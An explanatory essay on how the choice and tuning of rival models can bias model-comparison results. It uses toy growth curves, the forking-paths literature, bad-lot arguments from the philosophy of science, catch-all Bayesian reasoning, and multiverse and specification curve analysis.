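# Ruling out rival models: how much of the model space a study leaves unexplored

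## How can the choice of rival models bias a study's conclusion?

Researchers often defend a scientific result by model comparison, which means fitting their preferred model and a few others to the same data and showing that the others do worse. Psychologists use it to argue for one account of how people learn over another, and epidemiologists to argue for one curve of an outbreak. AI researchers use it for scaling laws, the formulas that predict an AI model's performance from its size, training data or computing power, and for forecasts of what AI systems will be able to do some years from now. A study's *rival models* are the models it compares with its preferred one in order to rule them out. The study's conclusion depends on which rivals the researchers choose.

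Besides picking rival models, a researcher decides which data to keep, which variables to use, what formula to fit and how to fit it. A *specification* is one complete set of such choices, which yields one result. The *model space* is all the specifications that someone could reasonably have used for the question, whether or not anyone ran them. A *fork* is a point where more than one choice is defensible. Common examples in *Addressing researcher degrees of freedom through minP adjustment* (2024) include how to handle missing values and whether to merge categories that hold only a handful of patients. Each fork multiplies the number of specifications, so ten forks with two options each make 1,024. According to *Preregistration for Experiments with AI Agents* (2026), the choices of prompt, model, sampling settings, retries and scoring metric multiply in the same way in experiments on AI agents.

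### Six numbers and three curves

Suppose a growing quantity, measured at times 0 to 5, has the values 1, 2, 4, 8, 15 and 28. To predict later values, we must first choose a *functional form*, a type of formula such as a straight line, an exponential or an S-curve. A fitting procedure then adjusts the numbers in the formula to minimize the *fitting loss*, which measures how far the model's predictions are from the data. Here the loss is the sum of the squared differences between the two.

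| Time | Data | Straight line | Exponential | S-curve |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 1 | −3.0 | 1.0 | 1.0 |
| 1 | 2 | 2.0 | 2.0 | 2.0 |
| 2 | 4 | 7.1 | 3.8 | 4.0 |
| 3 | 8 | 12.2 | 7.5 | 7.9 |
| 4 | 15 | 17.3 | 14.6 | 15.3 |
| 5 | 28 | 22.4 | 28.5 | 28.5 |
| Fitting loss | | 80.7 | 0.75 | 0.37 |
| 10 | not measured | 48 | 812 | 169 |

The best straight line clearly fails, because it starts below zero and runs too high in the middle and too low at the end. The exponential, exp(0.67t), nearly doubles at every step. The S-curve, 200/(1+199exp(−0.7t)), grows almost like an exponential at first and then levels off towards a ceiling of 200. Both curves come within 0.54 of all six values. But their predictions differ widely under *extrapolation*, which means using a model outside the range of the data behind it. At time 10, the exponential predicts about 812 and the S-curve about 169.

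Researchers who prefer the exponential might test it only against the straight line. The exponential's loss is less than a hundredth of the line's, so they would report exponential growth as confirmed and forecast 812. Every number in their study would be correct, but the comparison would show only that the data bend upwards. The S-curve also bends upwards, and they would not have tested it.

More careful fitting would not have helped much, for reasons that Sandberg, Armstrong and colleagues (2021) explain in *Sigmoids behaving badly*. The most common S-curve, the logistic, grows at a rate of k·y·(1−y/L), where y is the current value, k the initial growth rate and L the ceiling. While y is small compared with L, the bracket is close to 1 and the curve is practically an exponential. In the toy data, with a ceiling of 200, the bracket lowers the growth rate by 4% at time 3 and 14% at time 5,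 so only the last points carry much information about the ceiling. A ceiling of 400 fits as well: 400/(1+399exp(−0.683t)) is within 0.37 of every value, and it predicts about 279 at time 10. Sandberg and colleagues also construct S-curves that stay exponential until they reach half the ceiling. Before that point, even unlimited data without noise would fit a low ceiling and a high one equally well. According to *Forecasting* (2020), some people trust no estimate of the ceiling made before the curve's midpoint. The toy S-curve with a ceiling of 200 reaches its midpoint at about time 7.6, well after the measurements stop.

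A low fitting loss can also mislead because of *overfitting*, where a flexible model matches chance features of one sample and then predicts badly elsewhere. A polynomial with six adjustable coefficients passes exactly through all six toy values, so its loss is zero, but it gives −2 for time −1. Wilson and Collins (2019), in *Ten simple rules for the computational modeling of behavioral data*, describe the extreme case, a model of human choices with one parameter for each choice the person made, which fits those choices perfectly but can't predict new ones.

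The usual check is *cross-validation*, in which an analyst fits the model to part of the data and scores it on the rest. If the analyst holds back the value at time 5 and refits, the straight line predicts about 16, the exponential about 30 and the S-curve about 28. The true value is 28, which rules out the line and slightly favours the S-curve. But the S-curve had an advantage, because its ceiling of 200 was set before the refitting, and an analyst who had seen all six values could have chosen it to suit them. Cross-validation also scores only the models the analyst includes, and an accurate prediction at time 5 is weak evidence of accuracy at time 10.

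### One honest analysis

Choosing a ceiling after looking at the data is a minor example of a problem with p-values that psychologists and statisticians have argued about since 2011. A p-value is the probability of getting a result at least as extreme as the observed one if only chance were at work. By convention, a result with p below 0.05 counts as statistically significant, so a researcher testing an effect that does not exist should get a false positive one time in twenty.

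Simmons, Nelson and Simonsohn (2011), in *False-Positive Psychology*, showed how far the real false-positive rate can rise above the nominal 5%. They coined the term *researcher degrees of freedom* for the decisions a researcher makes while collecting and analysing data. They then simulated thousands of experiments on pure noise in which the researcher could choose between two outcome measures, add ten participants per group, control for gender, and drop one of three conditions. At least one analysis was significant in 61% of the simulated samples. They made the same point with a real experiment, in which 20 undergraduates listened to either "When I'm Sixty-Four" by the Beatles or an instrumental track. After adjusting for fathers' ages, they found that the Beatles group was nearly a year and a half younger, by date of birth, than the other group (p = 0.040).

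The simulated researcher in that study tries several analyses and keeps one that works. Doing this to reach significance is called *p-hacking* or fishing. Gelman and Loken (2013) argued in *The garden of forking paths* that a researcher who runs a single analysis in good faith can have the same problem. Let y be the data, φ all the analytic choices and T the test. A researcher who fixes the choices beforehand computes T(y; φ). One who fishes computes the test under many versions of φ and reports the best. The case in between is T(y; φ(y)), a single test whose details depend on the data. The researcher runs it once and can truthfully deny fishing. But a p-value refers to other data sets that chance might have produced, and with those data the same researcher would have run different tests, which are the *forking paths*.

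Gelman and Loken's best example is a 2013 study by the psychologists Beall and Tracy, who reported that women at peak fertility were three times as likely as other women to wear red or pink. Beall and Tracy replied to critics that they had set out to test one specific hypothesis, and Gelman and Loken believed them. But the hypothesis left many choices open. A pattern in red alone or in pink alone would also have fitted it. Beall and Tracy compared days 6 to 14 of the menstrual cycle, which they counted as fertile, with all other days. Another paper, in the same journal and year, compared days 7 to 14 with days 17 to 25 and ignored the rest. Each rule has a justification, and whichever one a researcher follows feels like the only natural choice. That is why Gelman and Loken came to regret the words "fishing" and "p-hacking", which sound like accusations and let researchers who know they did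 not fish conclude that the problem does not affect them.

How much harm forking paths do is less settled. Rubin (2017), in *An Evaluation of Four Solutions to the Forking Paths Problem*, treats a forking path as an if-then rule, such as "if the scores are skewed, take logarithms; otherwise leave them alone". Three such rules make eight potential tests, and he calculates that the false-alarm rate rises from 5% to 33.66%, which is the chance that at least one of eight independent tests gives a false alarm. But a researcher who runs just one of the eight, chosen for reasons unrelated to its result, still has a false-alarm rate of 5%. Rubin (2023) later took a similar position, arguing that neither forking paths nor p-hacking usually inflates the error rates that matter. So a fork does harm when whatever influences the choice of test also influences its result, as when a run of pink shirts in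 the sample suggests counting pink. In a 2024 essay, *Forking paths and workflow in statistical practice and communication*, Gelman calls forks a good thing and says the mistake is choosing just one path when the analyst could run them all, which is the idea behind multiverse analysis.

### Forks among the rivals

A model comparison often has no p-value, but it has the same branching structure. For each possible rival, researchers choose whether to test it and how hard to work at fitting it. *The Quality of Response Time Data Inference* raises the same two concerns about models of reaction times, where researchers choose a model and then a method of estimating its parameters. These choices can easily depend on the data. An analyst who favours an exponential and sees it beat a straight line by a hundred to one has little reason to keep looking. If the exponential had lost, the same analyst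 would probably have questioned the result, checked the code and tried some other curves.

The second fork can reverse a result even when the study includes the right rival. Suppose the toy study includes an S-curve. With the ceiling fixed at 200, the S-curve has a lower loss than the exponential. But if the analyst fixes the ceiling at 50, perhaps because 50 seems generous next to a highest value of 28, the S-curve's loss is about 7.3, roughly ten times the exponential's, even with the best growth rate available and the same starting value of 1. The analyst can then report that the study tested an S-curve and rejected it.

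Researchers can bias a comparison toward their own method without meaning to. Boulesteix and Eugster (2012), in *A plea for neutral comparison studies in computational sciences*, describe how this happens in papers that introduce a new method. If a programming error makes a competing method look slightly worse, the researchers tend to accept the poor result, whereas they would look for the error if it hurt their own method. They may also unintentionally leave a competitor's settings at bad values, or omit the strongest competitors, consciously or not. Pawel, Kook and Reeve (2022), in *Pitfalls and Potentials in Simulation Studies*, invented a prediction method with no expected advantage and showed how easily questionable research practices could make it look better than well-established methods.

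Machine learning offers the best measurements of badly fitted rivals, because many papers run the same methods on the same data. For example, the creators of The Well, a 15-terabyte collection of physics simulations, published scores for a few standard neural networks. They did almost no tuning, limited each training run to 12 hours, and presented the scores as illustrations, but later papers used them as benchmarks for new designs. In *Performance of Neural Operator Baselines on 'The Well' Dataset*, Pincha, Dimnaku and colleagues (2026) retuned one of these networks, trying tens of settings per data set under the same time limit and with less input information. Its error fell below the published figures for that network and its close relative on 15 of 17 tasks. On one task it fell at least 75-fold, and on another 22-fold. Beating the published score twentyfold on that second task would therefore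 not have shown that a new design was better than the old one. Pincha and colleagues trained each chosen configuration only once, so the small differences may be noise, but the large ones are very unlikely to be.

Many studies compare a new method with weak versions of its rivals. Ritzert's *A Living Leaderboard for Graph Machine Learning* (2026) collected results from 885 peer-reviewed papers on machine learning for networks. In 67.1% of the papers he analysed, at least one method's score was significantly worse than a score another paper had already recorded for the same method. Some of these gaps may be false, because a language model extracted the scores and could have matched results from different test procedures. A 2024 survey by McGreivy and Hakim, cited in *Selecting Language Models for Social Science* (2026), examined 76 papers claiming that machine learning solves a class of physics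 equations faster than standard numerical methods do. Sixty of them understated how well the standard methods perform. A weak rival can greatly inflate a reported speedup. In *AutoTuneBench* (2026), the same program is 10.6 times faster than a naive starting version but only 2.03 times faster than a fair one.

Some evidence suggests that generous tuning need not bias a comparison. In *On Hyperparameter Tuning on the Test Set*, Fregonara, Viering and van Gemert (2026) deliberately broke a textbook rule by tuning models on the same data they later used to score them. This inflated the scores but hardly changed the ranking, because every model was treated the same way. Generous tuning therefore does little harm to a ranking when it is applied to all the models. The harm comes from tuning the favoured model more than its rivals, which an even-handed study can avoid.

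Readers will struggle to tell which kind of study they are reading. A published comparison lists only the losing models that the researchers ran and chose to report. It seldom shows how many settings each model got, and Gelman complains in the 2024 essay that papers leave out things the researchers tried. Someone can still detect a poorly fitted rival by finding a better score elsewhere, as Ritzert did, or by refitting the model. But to notice that a rival was never tested, readers have to think of it themselves. In the toy study, they would see a loss of 80.7 for the straight line and 0.75 for the exponential, with no mention of the S-curve.

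## What follows when a few rival models fail?

The researchers in the toy study tested a straight line, saw it fail and reported exponential growth. Written out in full, their argument runs:

1. The true model is on the list of models compared.
2. Every model on the list except one has failed.
3. So the remaining model is the true one.

Philosophers call this an *eliminative argument*. It is logically valid, so anyone who accepts both premises has to accept the conclusion. Researchers put nearly all their work into the second premise, which the fitting losses are meant to support, and often leave the first unstated. But the conclusion depends on the first premise too, and even a million more measurements of the straight line's failure between times 0 and 5 would not show that the list of models was complete.

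A forecaster only needs a model that is close enough at time 10, so the first premise could be weakened to say that the list contains such a model rather than a true one. Even this weaker premise can be false if the list contains only a straight line and an exponential.

The physicist Pierre Duhem argued that refuting one of two rival hypotheses in physics does not prove the other. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Underdetermination of Scientific Theory* quotes his contrast with geometry, where if one of two contradictory theorems is false, the other must be true. In the debate over whether light is a swarm of particles or a wave in some medium, an experiment could refute the particle theory without proving the wave theory, because light might be something else. Physicists have since dropped both of the theories Duhem described.

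### The best of a bad lot

The philosopher Bas van Fraassen used this worry to object to *inference to the best explanation*, the practice of accepting whichever available hypothesis best explains the evidence. He argued that this hypothesis may be "the best of a bad lot". *A Defence of Van Fraassen's Critique of Abductive Inference* (Ladyman, Douven and colleagues, 1997), which van Fraassen co-wrote, spells out the premise that the inference needs: no explanation we have failed to think of is as good as the best one we have. Anyone who draws the inference has to give a reason for thinking that the truth is among the available hypotheses, and van Fraassen does not have to show that it probably isn't.

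Peter Lipton, a defender of this kind of inference, proposed comparing a hypothesis H with its negation, not-H, because the two cover every possibility by logic alone. In *Reactionary Responses to the Bad Lot Objection*, Dellsén explains why this doesn't work, using the example of someone who comes home to a broken lock, overturned furniture and missing valuables. The hypothesis that someone broke in explains all this, but its negation explains none of it, so there is no rival explanation to compare. Similarly, "the growth is not exponential" predicts no value for time 3, so it has no fitting loss. To score it, an analyst must break it down into particular curves, which again requires the full list.

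Other defenders change the rule. Davey (2024), in *There Are No Bad Lots*, allows the inference only to people who already have certain justified beliefs about all the easily available explanations, so the inference comes fairly late in an inquiry. This would be a good rule for model comparisons. The toy researchers would fail it, because anyone who has read about epidemics or population growth can think of an S-curve. The rule gives less protection against a model that nobody would easily think of.

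Kyle Stanford, the philosopher who wrote the encyclopedia entry, thinks there are often models that fit the evidence but that nobody has thought of, which he calls *unconceived alternatives*. Mechanics went from Aristotle to Descartes to Newton to its present form, and at each stage the available evidence also supported the later theory, which nobody had yet conceived. *Should a Historically Motivated Anti-Realist Be a Stanfordite?* notes that general relativity can explain all the data Newton had, but Einstein did not conceive it until the twentieth century. Stanford infers that today's scientists are probably missing alternatives too. Philip Kitcher had already answered a related worry in 1993, that a theory might have rivals that make exactly the same predictions. He asked the doubter to produce an actual rival first.

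In fundamental physics, where a serious rival may take a century to find, Kitcher's demand has some force against Stanford too. It has much less in curve fitting, where anyone can write down a rival in a minute, because infinitely many curves pass through any finite set of points. The encyclopedia entry warns against reading much into this, since scientists rarely test fundamental theories by fitting curves. But growth forecasts and scaling laws are fitted curves, so the point applies to them directly. Their missing rivals are mostly models that people know about but did not run.

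### Closed and open lists

Statisticians have their own terms for whether the first premise holds, which go back to a 1994 book by Bernardo and Smith. Yao, Vehtari and colleagues (2017), in *Using stacking to average Bayesian predictive distributions*, set them out as follows. A list of candidate models is *closed* if the true model is on it, though nobody knows which one it is. It is *complete* if the true model is not on the list but the analysts could in principle describe it, and they use the listed models because they are easier to compute or explain. It is *open* if the analysts know that the true model is missing and can't write it down. The line between the last two is blurry, and *Frequentist Oracle Properties of Bayesian Stacking Estimators* (2024) acknowledges that statisticians don't entirely agree on it. (Many of them call the list itself the "model space". In the wider sense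 used here, the model space also includes the reasonable models that nobody listed.)

Some standard methods assume that the list of models includes the true one. Bayesian model averaging, for example, gives each model a probability and weights the models' predictions by those probabilities. Yao and colleagues point out that when the true model is missing, the probability of the listed model closest to the truth still approaches 100% as data accumulate. This is the model's probability given that one of the listed models is true, but readers will usually take it as an unconditional probability that the model is true.

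According to *Model Averaging and its Use in Economics* (2017), most theoretical guarantees for the method assume a closed list, although an open one is clearly more realistic in economics. It is also odd to give prior probabilities to models you already believe are all false, though most of the literature does so. Yao and colleagues recommend *stacking* instead, which looks for the blend of models that best predicts held-back data. This avoids relying on one false model, but a blend can only use models on the list, so a weighted average of a rising straight line and an exponential can never level off.

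### Leaving room for the unlisted

Another approach is to put the missing models on the list as a single entry. A *catch-all hypothesis* is the possibility that the truth is some model nobody has listed. Let F be the favoured model, R₁ and R₂ its two rivals, C the catch-all and E the data. Bayes' rule then gives the probability of F after seeing the data:

P(F | E) = P(F)·P(E | F) / [P(F)·P(E | F) + P(R₁)·P(E | R₁) + P(R₂)·P(E | R₂) + P(C)·P(E | C)]

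Suppose the analysts start with a probability of 0.30 for the favourite, 0.10 for each rival and 0.50 for everything unlisted. The data then eliminate both rivals, so P(E | R₁) and P(E | R₂) are zero and their terms vanish. Write r for P(E | C)/P(E | F), which measures how well the unlisted models predicted the data compared with the favourite. What remains is

P(F | E) = 0.30 / (0.30 + 0.50r).

If the unlisted models predicted the data as well as the favourite did, r is 1 and the favourite's probability is 0.30/0.80 = 0.375. The favourite is still more likely false than true, even though every rival in the study has failed. The rivals' 0.20 of probability goes to the favourite and the catch-all in proportion to what each had before, so the favourite gains only 0.075 and the catch-all gains 0.125. Analysts who left out the catch-all would have started with 0.60, 0.20 and 0.20, and the same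 data would have raised the favourite's probability to 1.

The answer depends heavily on r:

| How well the unlisted models predict the data, relative to the favourite (r) | Probability of the favourite |
|---|---|
| Twice as well (2) | 0.23 |
| Equally well (1) | 0.375 |
| Half as well (0.5) | 0.55 |
| A tenth as well (0.1) | 0.86 |
| A hundredth as well (0.01) | 0.98 |

The favourite's probability reaches 0.95 only if it gave the data at least about 32 times the probability that the unlisted models did. If the unlisted models gave the data more than 1.4 times the probability that the favourite did, the favourite ends up below its starting probability of 0.30, even though both rivals have been ruled out.

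The value of r depends on the catch-all's likelihood, which is an average over all the unlisted models, weighted by their plausibility. Most possible curves would never have produced 1, 2, 4, 8, 15 and 28, and they pull the average down, so a defender of the exponential can fairly argue for an r below 1. But the argument requires some idea of which models the catch-all contains. It also fails if the researchers adjusted the favourite after seeing the data, because that inflates P(E | F) and makes r look smaller than it is.

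In *New Theory about Old Evidence*, Wenmackers and Romeijn (2016) build a version of Bayesian reasoning around the catch-all. They leave its prior and likelihood as unknowns because "none of the above" makes no predictions. The 0.50 and the values of r above are therefore only illustrations. On Wenmackers and Romeijn's account, the ratio between the probabilities of listed models can still be calculated, since the unknown terms cancel.

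That ratio can be enormous and still mislead, as their own example illustrates. A food inspector orders five dishes and tests each for *Salmonella*. A dish has a 1% chance of infection if the kitchen takes proper precautions and a 20% chance if it does not. All five tests come back positive. The probability of that is 0.01⁵, or one in ten billion, for the careful kitchen and 0.2⁵, or 0.00032, for the careless one. The data therefore favour carelessness by more than three million to one, and an inspector who considered only these two explanations and started with even odds would be almost certain of it. But the test strips may be contaminated, which would make every test positive. If contamination had a prior probability of only 1%, with the rest split evenly between the two kitchens, its probability after the tests would be about 98%. The low likelihood of even the better listed model, 0.00032,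 was a warning that an explanation might be missing, and the ratio between the two models doesn't show it.

Some researchers do assign probabilities to unlisted models. *A Bayesian Model of Credence in Low Energy Supersymmetry* (2024) models physicists' confidence in supersymmetry, a theory that predicts partner particles for the known ones. It gives a default physicist a modest prior for some of the possible unconceived explanations, based on experience in similar contexts, and gives a pessimist twice that prior. A factor of two also matters in the worked example, where halving the catch-all to 0.25 and scaling up the other three models in proportion would have raised the favourite's final probability from 0.375 to 0.64.

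In a blog post on psychology, Gelman gives a reason not to give the catch-all too low a probability. Words about old age might make students walk more slowly, or faster, or more slowly only if they like old people, and the effect might depend on their sex, their politics or whether they have an older sibling. Each story is plausible, but they can't all be probable, because their probabilities must add up to about 1. Gelman concludes that a Bayesian can stop worrying about other analyses the researcher might have run, but has to worry about other models as plausible as the favourite.

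### Five ways to make a rival fail

The rivals so far have failed fairly, but the second premise also depends on the analyst's choices. The toy data show how an analyst who favours the exponential can make a decent rival fail, deliberately or by accident.

The simplest way to rule out a rival idea wrongly is to test only a weak version of it. Suppose the rival is polynomial growth, in which the quantity rises with powers of time such as t² or t³. A straight line is the weakest version, with a loss of 80.7. A quadratic has a loss of 4.5, and a cubic has a loss of 0.16, which is lower than the exponential's 0.75. The cubic's forecast for time 10 is about 224, compared with 812 for the exponential. A rival can also be weak because nobody tuned it. If the analyst gives the S-curve the exponential's growth rate of 0.67 instead of its own 0.7, its loss rises from 0.37 to 11.1.

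Parameter limits that are too tight cause a similar problem. As the previous section described, the exponential beats an S-curve with a ceiling of 50 by about ten to one. If the analyst had set the limit at 100, the S-curve would have won, with a loss of about 0.54. In a Bayesian comparison, limits that are too loose also cause problems. In an example from Yao and colleagues, a parameter's value is probably between −1 and 1. Widening its prior from a scale of 10 to 100 hardly changes the fit but divides the model's probability by roughly 10.

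The ranking of the models can also depend on the scale on which the analyst measures errors. The cubic fits better than the exponential in raw units, but it misses by 6% at time 0 and 9% at time 1, where the values are small. If the analyst keeps both fitted curves and scores them on logarithms, which in effect measures percentage errors, the exponential has the lower loss, 0.009 against the cubic's 0.013. The ranking reverses because the curves were fitted on one scale and scored on another. When both are refitted to the logarithms, the cubic is ahead again, with about a quarter of the exponential's loss.

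The choice of data window can be even more damaging. The first four values are 1, 2, 4 and 8, an exact doubling at each step. An analyst who stops at time 3 can fit an exponential with zero loss, and it forecasts 1,024 for time 10. No S-curve with a finite ceiling can match a perfect doubling. The only evidence of slowing is in the last two values, 15 and 28, where doubling would have given 16 and 32.

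Finally, the analyst chooses how to measure success. The exponential's fitting loss is almost five times the cubic's. If the analyst instead holds back the value at time 5 and uses each curve to predict it, the cubic gives 26 and the exponential about 30. The true value is 28, so the two perform about equally well. This measure is arguably fairer, because a cubic has four adjustable coefficients and there are only six values to fit. Most of these choices are defensible, so a reader can't dismiss a study just because it made one of them.

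### What can stand in for a full list?

Scientists learn things even though nobody can test every model, so something must make up for the gap in the first premise at least some of the time. Three candidates come up repeatedly.

Stathis Psillos answered van Fraassen by arguing that scientists' background theories already rule out most of the possible hypotheses. Ladyman and colleagues reply that this begs the question, since the realist's best-known arguments for believing those theories also use inference to the best explanation. That is a serious problem for a general defence of the method, but it is less serious when the background knowledge comes from another source. Suppose the toy data count infected people in a town of 500. A head count is then enough to show that the exponential's forecast of 812 is impossible, however well the curve fits the data. But we can't tell from the head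 count whether the outbreak will stop at 170 or 400. In the dispute over growth curves for AI capability, there is no comparable count to use.

Another candidate is parsimony, the preference for simpler models. The Akaike information criterion, or AIC, equals −2 times the logarithm of the maximum likelihood, plus 2 for each adjustable parameter, and lower is better. Its cousin BIC replaces the 2 with the logarithm of the number of data points, which is a heavier penalty once there are eight or more. If the errors follow a normal distribution, the first part of AIC for the toy data comes to 6·ln(loss/6) plus a constant. Dropping the constant and tuning every curve properly gives these scores:

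| Model | Adjustable parameters | Tuned loss | AIC |
|---|---|---|---|
| Straight line | 2 | 80.7 | 19.6 |
| Exponential | 1 | 0.70 | −10.9 |
| Cubic | 4 | 0.16 | −13.8 |
| S-curve | 2 | 0.04 | −26.5 |

The exponential is the simplest curve here, but the S-curve's second parameter improves the fit by about 18 points and adds a penalty of only 2. Six data points are too few to take these scores very seriously, and a common correction for small samples divides by zero when applied to the cubic. Penalties like these are good at preventing a flexible model from scoring best merely because it is flexible, but they don't account for models left out of the comparison. A study that ran AIC on only the straight line and the exponential would correctly calculate a 30-point advantage for the exponential, even though the S-curve scores better than both.

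Parsimony can't determine the S-curve's ceiling either, because the versions with ceilings of 200 and 400 in the previous section fit about equally well and have the same number of parameters.

In theory, parsimony can do better when applied to a complete list of hypotheses. *A Philosophical Treatise of Universal Induction* (2011) describes a list that contains every reasonable hypothesis from the start. Each hypothesis H gets a prior of 2^(−K(H)), where K(H) is the length of the shortest computer program that expresses it. The more complex a model has to be to fit the data, the lower its prior. But no program can compute K(H) in general, so in practice analysts still have to choose a handful of curves.

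The third candidate is severe testing, which the philosopher Deborah Mayo has developed since the 1990s. In *Severe Testing*, Mayo (2025) counts data as evidence for a hypothesis only if the hypothesis agrees with the data and would very probably not have passed so well if it were false. Beating a weak rival does not meet the second condition. Mayo illustrates this with an example from van Dongen, Sprenger and Wagenmakers, whose Bayesian account of testing she criticises. A single white swan refutes "all swans are black", so it gives "90% of swans are white" infinitely strong support relative to that rival. But it does almost nothing to rule out 30%, 60% or any other percentage. Mayo's name for treating such comparative support as evidence for the hypothesis is the fallacy of non-exhaustive contrastivism.

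*Notes on Mayo's Notion of Severity* objects that applying the second condition requires knowing all the alternatives in advance, which would bring the whole problem back. This matters less for narrow claims. *Coping With Severe Test Anxiety* (Roberts, 2013) gives the example of a claim that two factors have a correlation of at least 0.6. In every alternative, the correlation is lower, so a tester can deal with them all together without listing them. A similar approach works for the toy data if no measurement is off by more than 1. The true rise is then at most 3 over the first step and at least 11 over the last, which rules out every curve whose growth never speeds up, including curves nobody has thought of. The claim that growth sped up between times 0 and 5 has therefore passed a severe test without a list of rivals.

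Mayo limits the claim to possibilities within a statistical model. A severe test needs alternatives that cover all of them, and the model's assumptions need separate checks. In the toy case, the conclusion depends on the measurements being accurate to within 1.

Roberts shows that tests of a theory are not severe when a rival agrees with the theory wherever anyone has tested it and differs elsewhere. Newton's theory of gravity passed many tests in the solar system. If general relativity is true, Newton's theory would very probably have passed those tests anyway, so on Mayo's definition none of them was severe. This holds even though nobody had thought of general relativity at the time. Roberts adds that a theory in which gravity follows Newton's law here and some other law far away would also have passed them.

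"Growth will stay exponential until time 10" is a claim of this kind. If the true curve had a ceiling of 200, the measurements up to time 5 would still have looked almost exponential. Mayo advises testing large theories piece by piece for specific errors. The toy researchers tested one piece, whether growth is a straight line between times 0 and 5, and they can report a firm answer.

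## How do multiverse and specification curve analysis work?

In a *multiverse analysis*, an analyst runs every defensible set of choices and reports all the results, instead of defending one set against a few rivals. The analyst first names the *estimand*, the exact quantity to estimate, such as the effect of gender on wages. Without a common estimand, the results could differ because they measure different quantities. The analyst then lists the defensible options for each choice and combines them in every possible way. A *specification curve* plots the resulting estimates in order of size and shows the choices behind each one. Researchers in some fields call much the same procedure as multiverse analysis "multimodel analysis" or "vibration of effects", according to *Visualizing vastness* (2026).

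Economists tried something similar decades ago with *extreme bounds analysis*, a method associated with Edward Leamer, who published "Let's Take the Con Out of Econometrics" in 1983. *Specification Curve* (Simonsohn, Simmons and Nelson, 2015) describes the method as running a regression with every possible combination of control variables, the other influences the regression adjusts for. A relationship counts as robust only if it is statistically significant in every regression. This standard is harsh because one badly chosen regression can make a real effect fail the test. Xavier Sala-i-Martin's "I Just Ran Two Million Regressions" (1997) relaxed the standard by requiring only that the weighted average across the regressions be significant. Both methods vary only the control variables, so they ignore other choices, such as which data to drop or how to measure the outcome.

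### One study, 120 ways

*Increasing Transparency Through a Multiverse Analysis* (Steegen et al., 2016) named multiverse analysis and demonstrated it on the 2013 paper by Durante, Rae and Griskevicius mentioned earlier. That paper compared women on days 7 to 14 of the menstrual cycle with women on days 17 to 25. It reported that single women were less religious when fertile, while women in relationships were more religious. Its second study found the same pattern, and also found that fertile single women leaned towards Barack Obama and fertile women in relationships towards Mitt Romney.

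Steegen et al. started by listing the forks in the data processing, and found five:

- which days of the cycle count as high and low fertility (five options)
- how to estimate the date of a woman's next period (two options in the first study, three in the second)
- which women count as single (three options)
- whether to exclude women with irregular cycles, and by which measure (three options)
- whether to exclude women who were unsure of their dates (two options)

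They took the options from published work where they could. Durante and various collaborators had used all five definitions of fertile days in papers from 2011 to 2015.

Crossing the options for the first study gives 5 × 2 × 3 × 3 × 2 = 180 combinations, but some are incoherent. An analyst can calculate a woman's cycle length from the dates of her last two periods, or use the length she reports as typical. Using one figure to decide whether her cycle is regular and the other to predict her next period makes little sense. There are two such mismatches, each affecting 5 × 3 × 2 = 30 combinations, so 120 remain. In the second study, the women also predicted the date of their next period, which raises the total to 270 combinations, or 210 without the mismatches.

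Steegen et al. then ran the original statistical test on every version of the data. The test checks whether fertility relates to the outcome differently in single women than in women with partners.

| Outcome | Published p-value | Specifications | Share with p < 0.05 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Religiosity, first study | 0.012 | 120 | 6% |
| Religiosity, second study | 0.004 | 210 | 42% |
| Fiscal attitudes | not significant | 210 | 8% |
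| Social attitudes | 0.001 | 210 | 49% |
| Voting preference | 0.004 | 210 | 46% |
| Donation preference | 0.002 | 210 | 57% |

The published result for religiosity in the first study was one of only seven significant results among 120 specifications. The p-values were spread almost evenly between 0 and 1, as they would be on average if there were no effect. Steegen et al. concluded that the finding was too fragile to take seriously. For four of the other outcomes, about half the specifications gave a significant result, so the conclusion depends on which specifications a reader finds convincing.

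The last step is to find out which forks cause the spread. For social attitudes, significance depends almost entirely on how the analyst classifies the women who described themselves as "dating or involved with only one partner". The result is nearly always significant if they are counted as single, as Durante and colleagues did, but not if they are counted as being in a relationship. A less ambiguous question would have removed this fork and cut the two multiverses to 40 and 70 specifications. Steegen et al. call this *deflating* the multiverse and recommend doing it through better measurement and more precise theory.

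Preregistration, in which researchers publish their analysis plan before they see the data, stops the data from influencing their choices but doesn't reduce the number of reasonable analyses in the multiverse. The researchers still run only one of them, so readers can't see what results the others would give. Simonsohn and colleagues suggest combining preregistration with specification curve analysis by preregistering the entire set of specifications.

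### Twelve forecasts from six numbers

The multiverse for the fertility study covered only data processing. Steegen et al. kept the original statistical models and noted that an analyst could cross a multiverse of data sets with a multiverse of models. The toy growth data (1, 2, 4, 8, 15 and 28) are simple enough to do this by hand. The estimand is the value at time 10, and the analyst sees three forks:

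- **Data:** keep all six values, or drop the first two, because a small measurement error matters most when the value is only 1 or 2.
- **Functional form:** an exponential, an S-curve with a ceiling of 200, or an S-curve with a ceiling of 400.
- **Fitting method:** use only the first and last values, as people do when they quote a compound growth rate, or find the best line through all the values after a logarithmic transformation.

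That makes 2 × 3 × 2 = 12 specifications. The easiest to calculate is the exponential through the first and last of the six values. The quantity grew 28-fold in five steps, so five more steps multiply it by 28 again, giving 784. For an S-curve with ceiling L, the ratio y/(L−y), the current value divided by the room left under the ceiling, grows by a constant factor. With a ceiling of 200, this ratio rises from 1/199 to 28/172, or about 32-fold. Another 32-fold rise takes it to about 5.27, which means a value of 168. The other fitting method fits a least-squares line to the logarithms of the values or, for an S-curve, of the ratios.

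| Data and fitting method | Exponential | S-curve, ceiling 200 | S-curve, ceiling 400 |
|---|---|---|---|
| All six values, best line | 824 | 168 | 280 |
| All six values, first and last only | 784 | 168 | 277 |
| Last four values, best line | 720 | 167 | 272 |
| Last four values, first and last only | 717 | 168 | 273 |

The forecasts range from 167 to 824. The choice of data and fitting method changes a forecast by about 15% at most, while the choice of curve can change it almost fivefold. An analyst who considered only exponential curves would have obtained four forecasts between 717 and 824, and could have honestly reported that the forecast was robust. A multiverse analysis protects against arbitrary choices only for the decisions the analyst lists, and the list may leave out the decision that matters most.

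### Drawing the curve

Simonsohn, Simmons and Nelson, who also ran the Beatles experiment, extended the approach by standardising how to display the results and adding a significance test for the whole set of results. They published their 2015 working paper in 2020 as *Specification curve analysis*.

Simonsohn and colleagues include a specification if it is consistent with the theory under test, if they expect it to be statistically valid, and if it does not duplicate another one. For example, log(x + 1) and log(x + 1.1) are duplicates, so only one belongs in the set. In the toy multiverse, an analyst who kept only the last two values would get the same line from both fitting methods and should count it once. If the set is too large to run in full, a random sample of a few thousand specifications is enough. Experts often disagree about which specifications qualify, and Simonsohn and colleagues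 do not expect their method to end such disputes.

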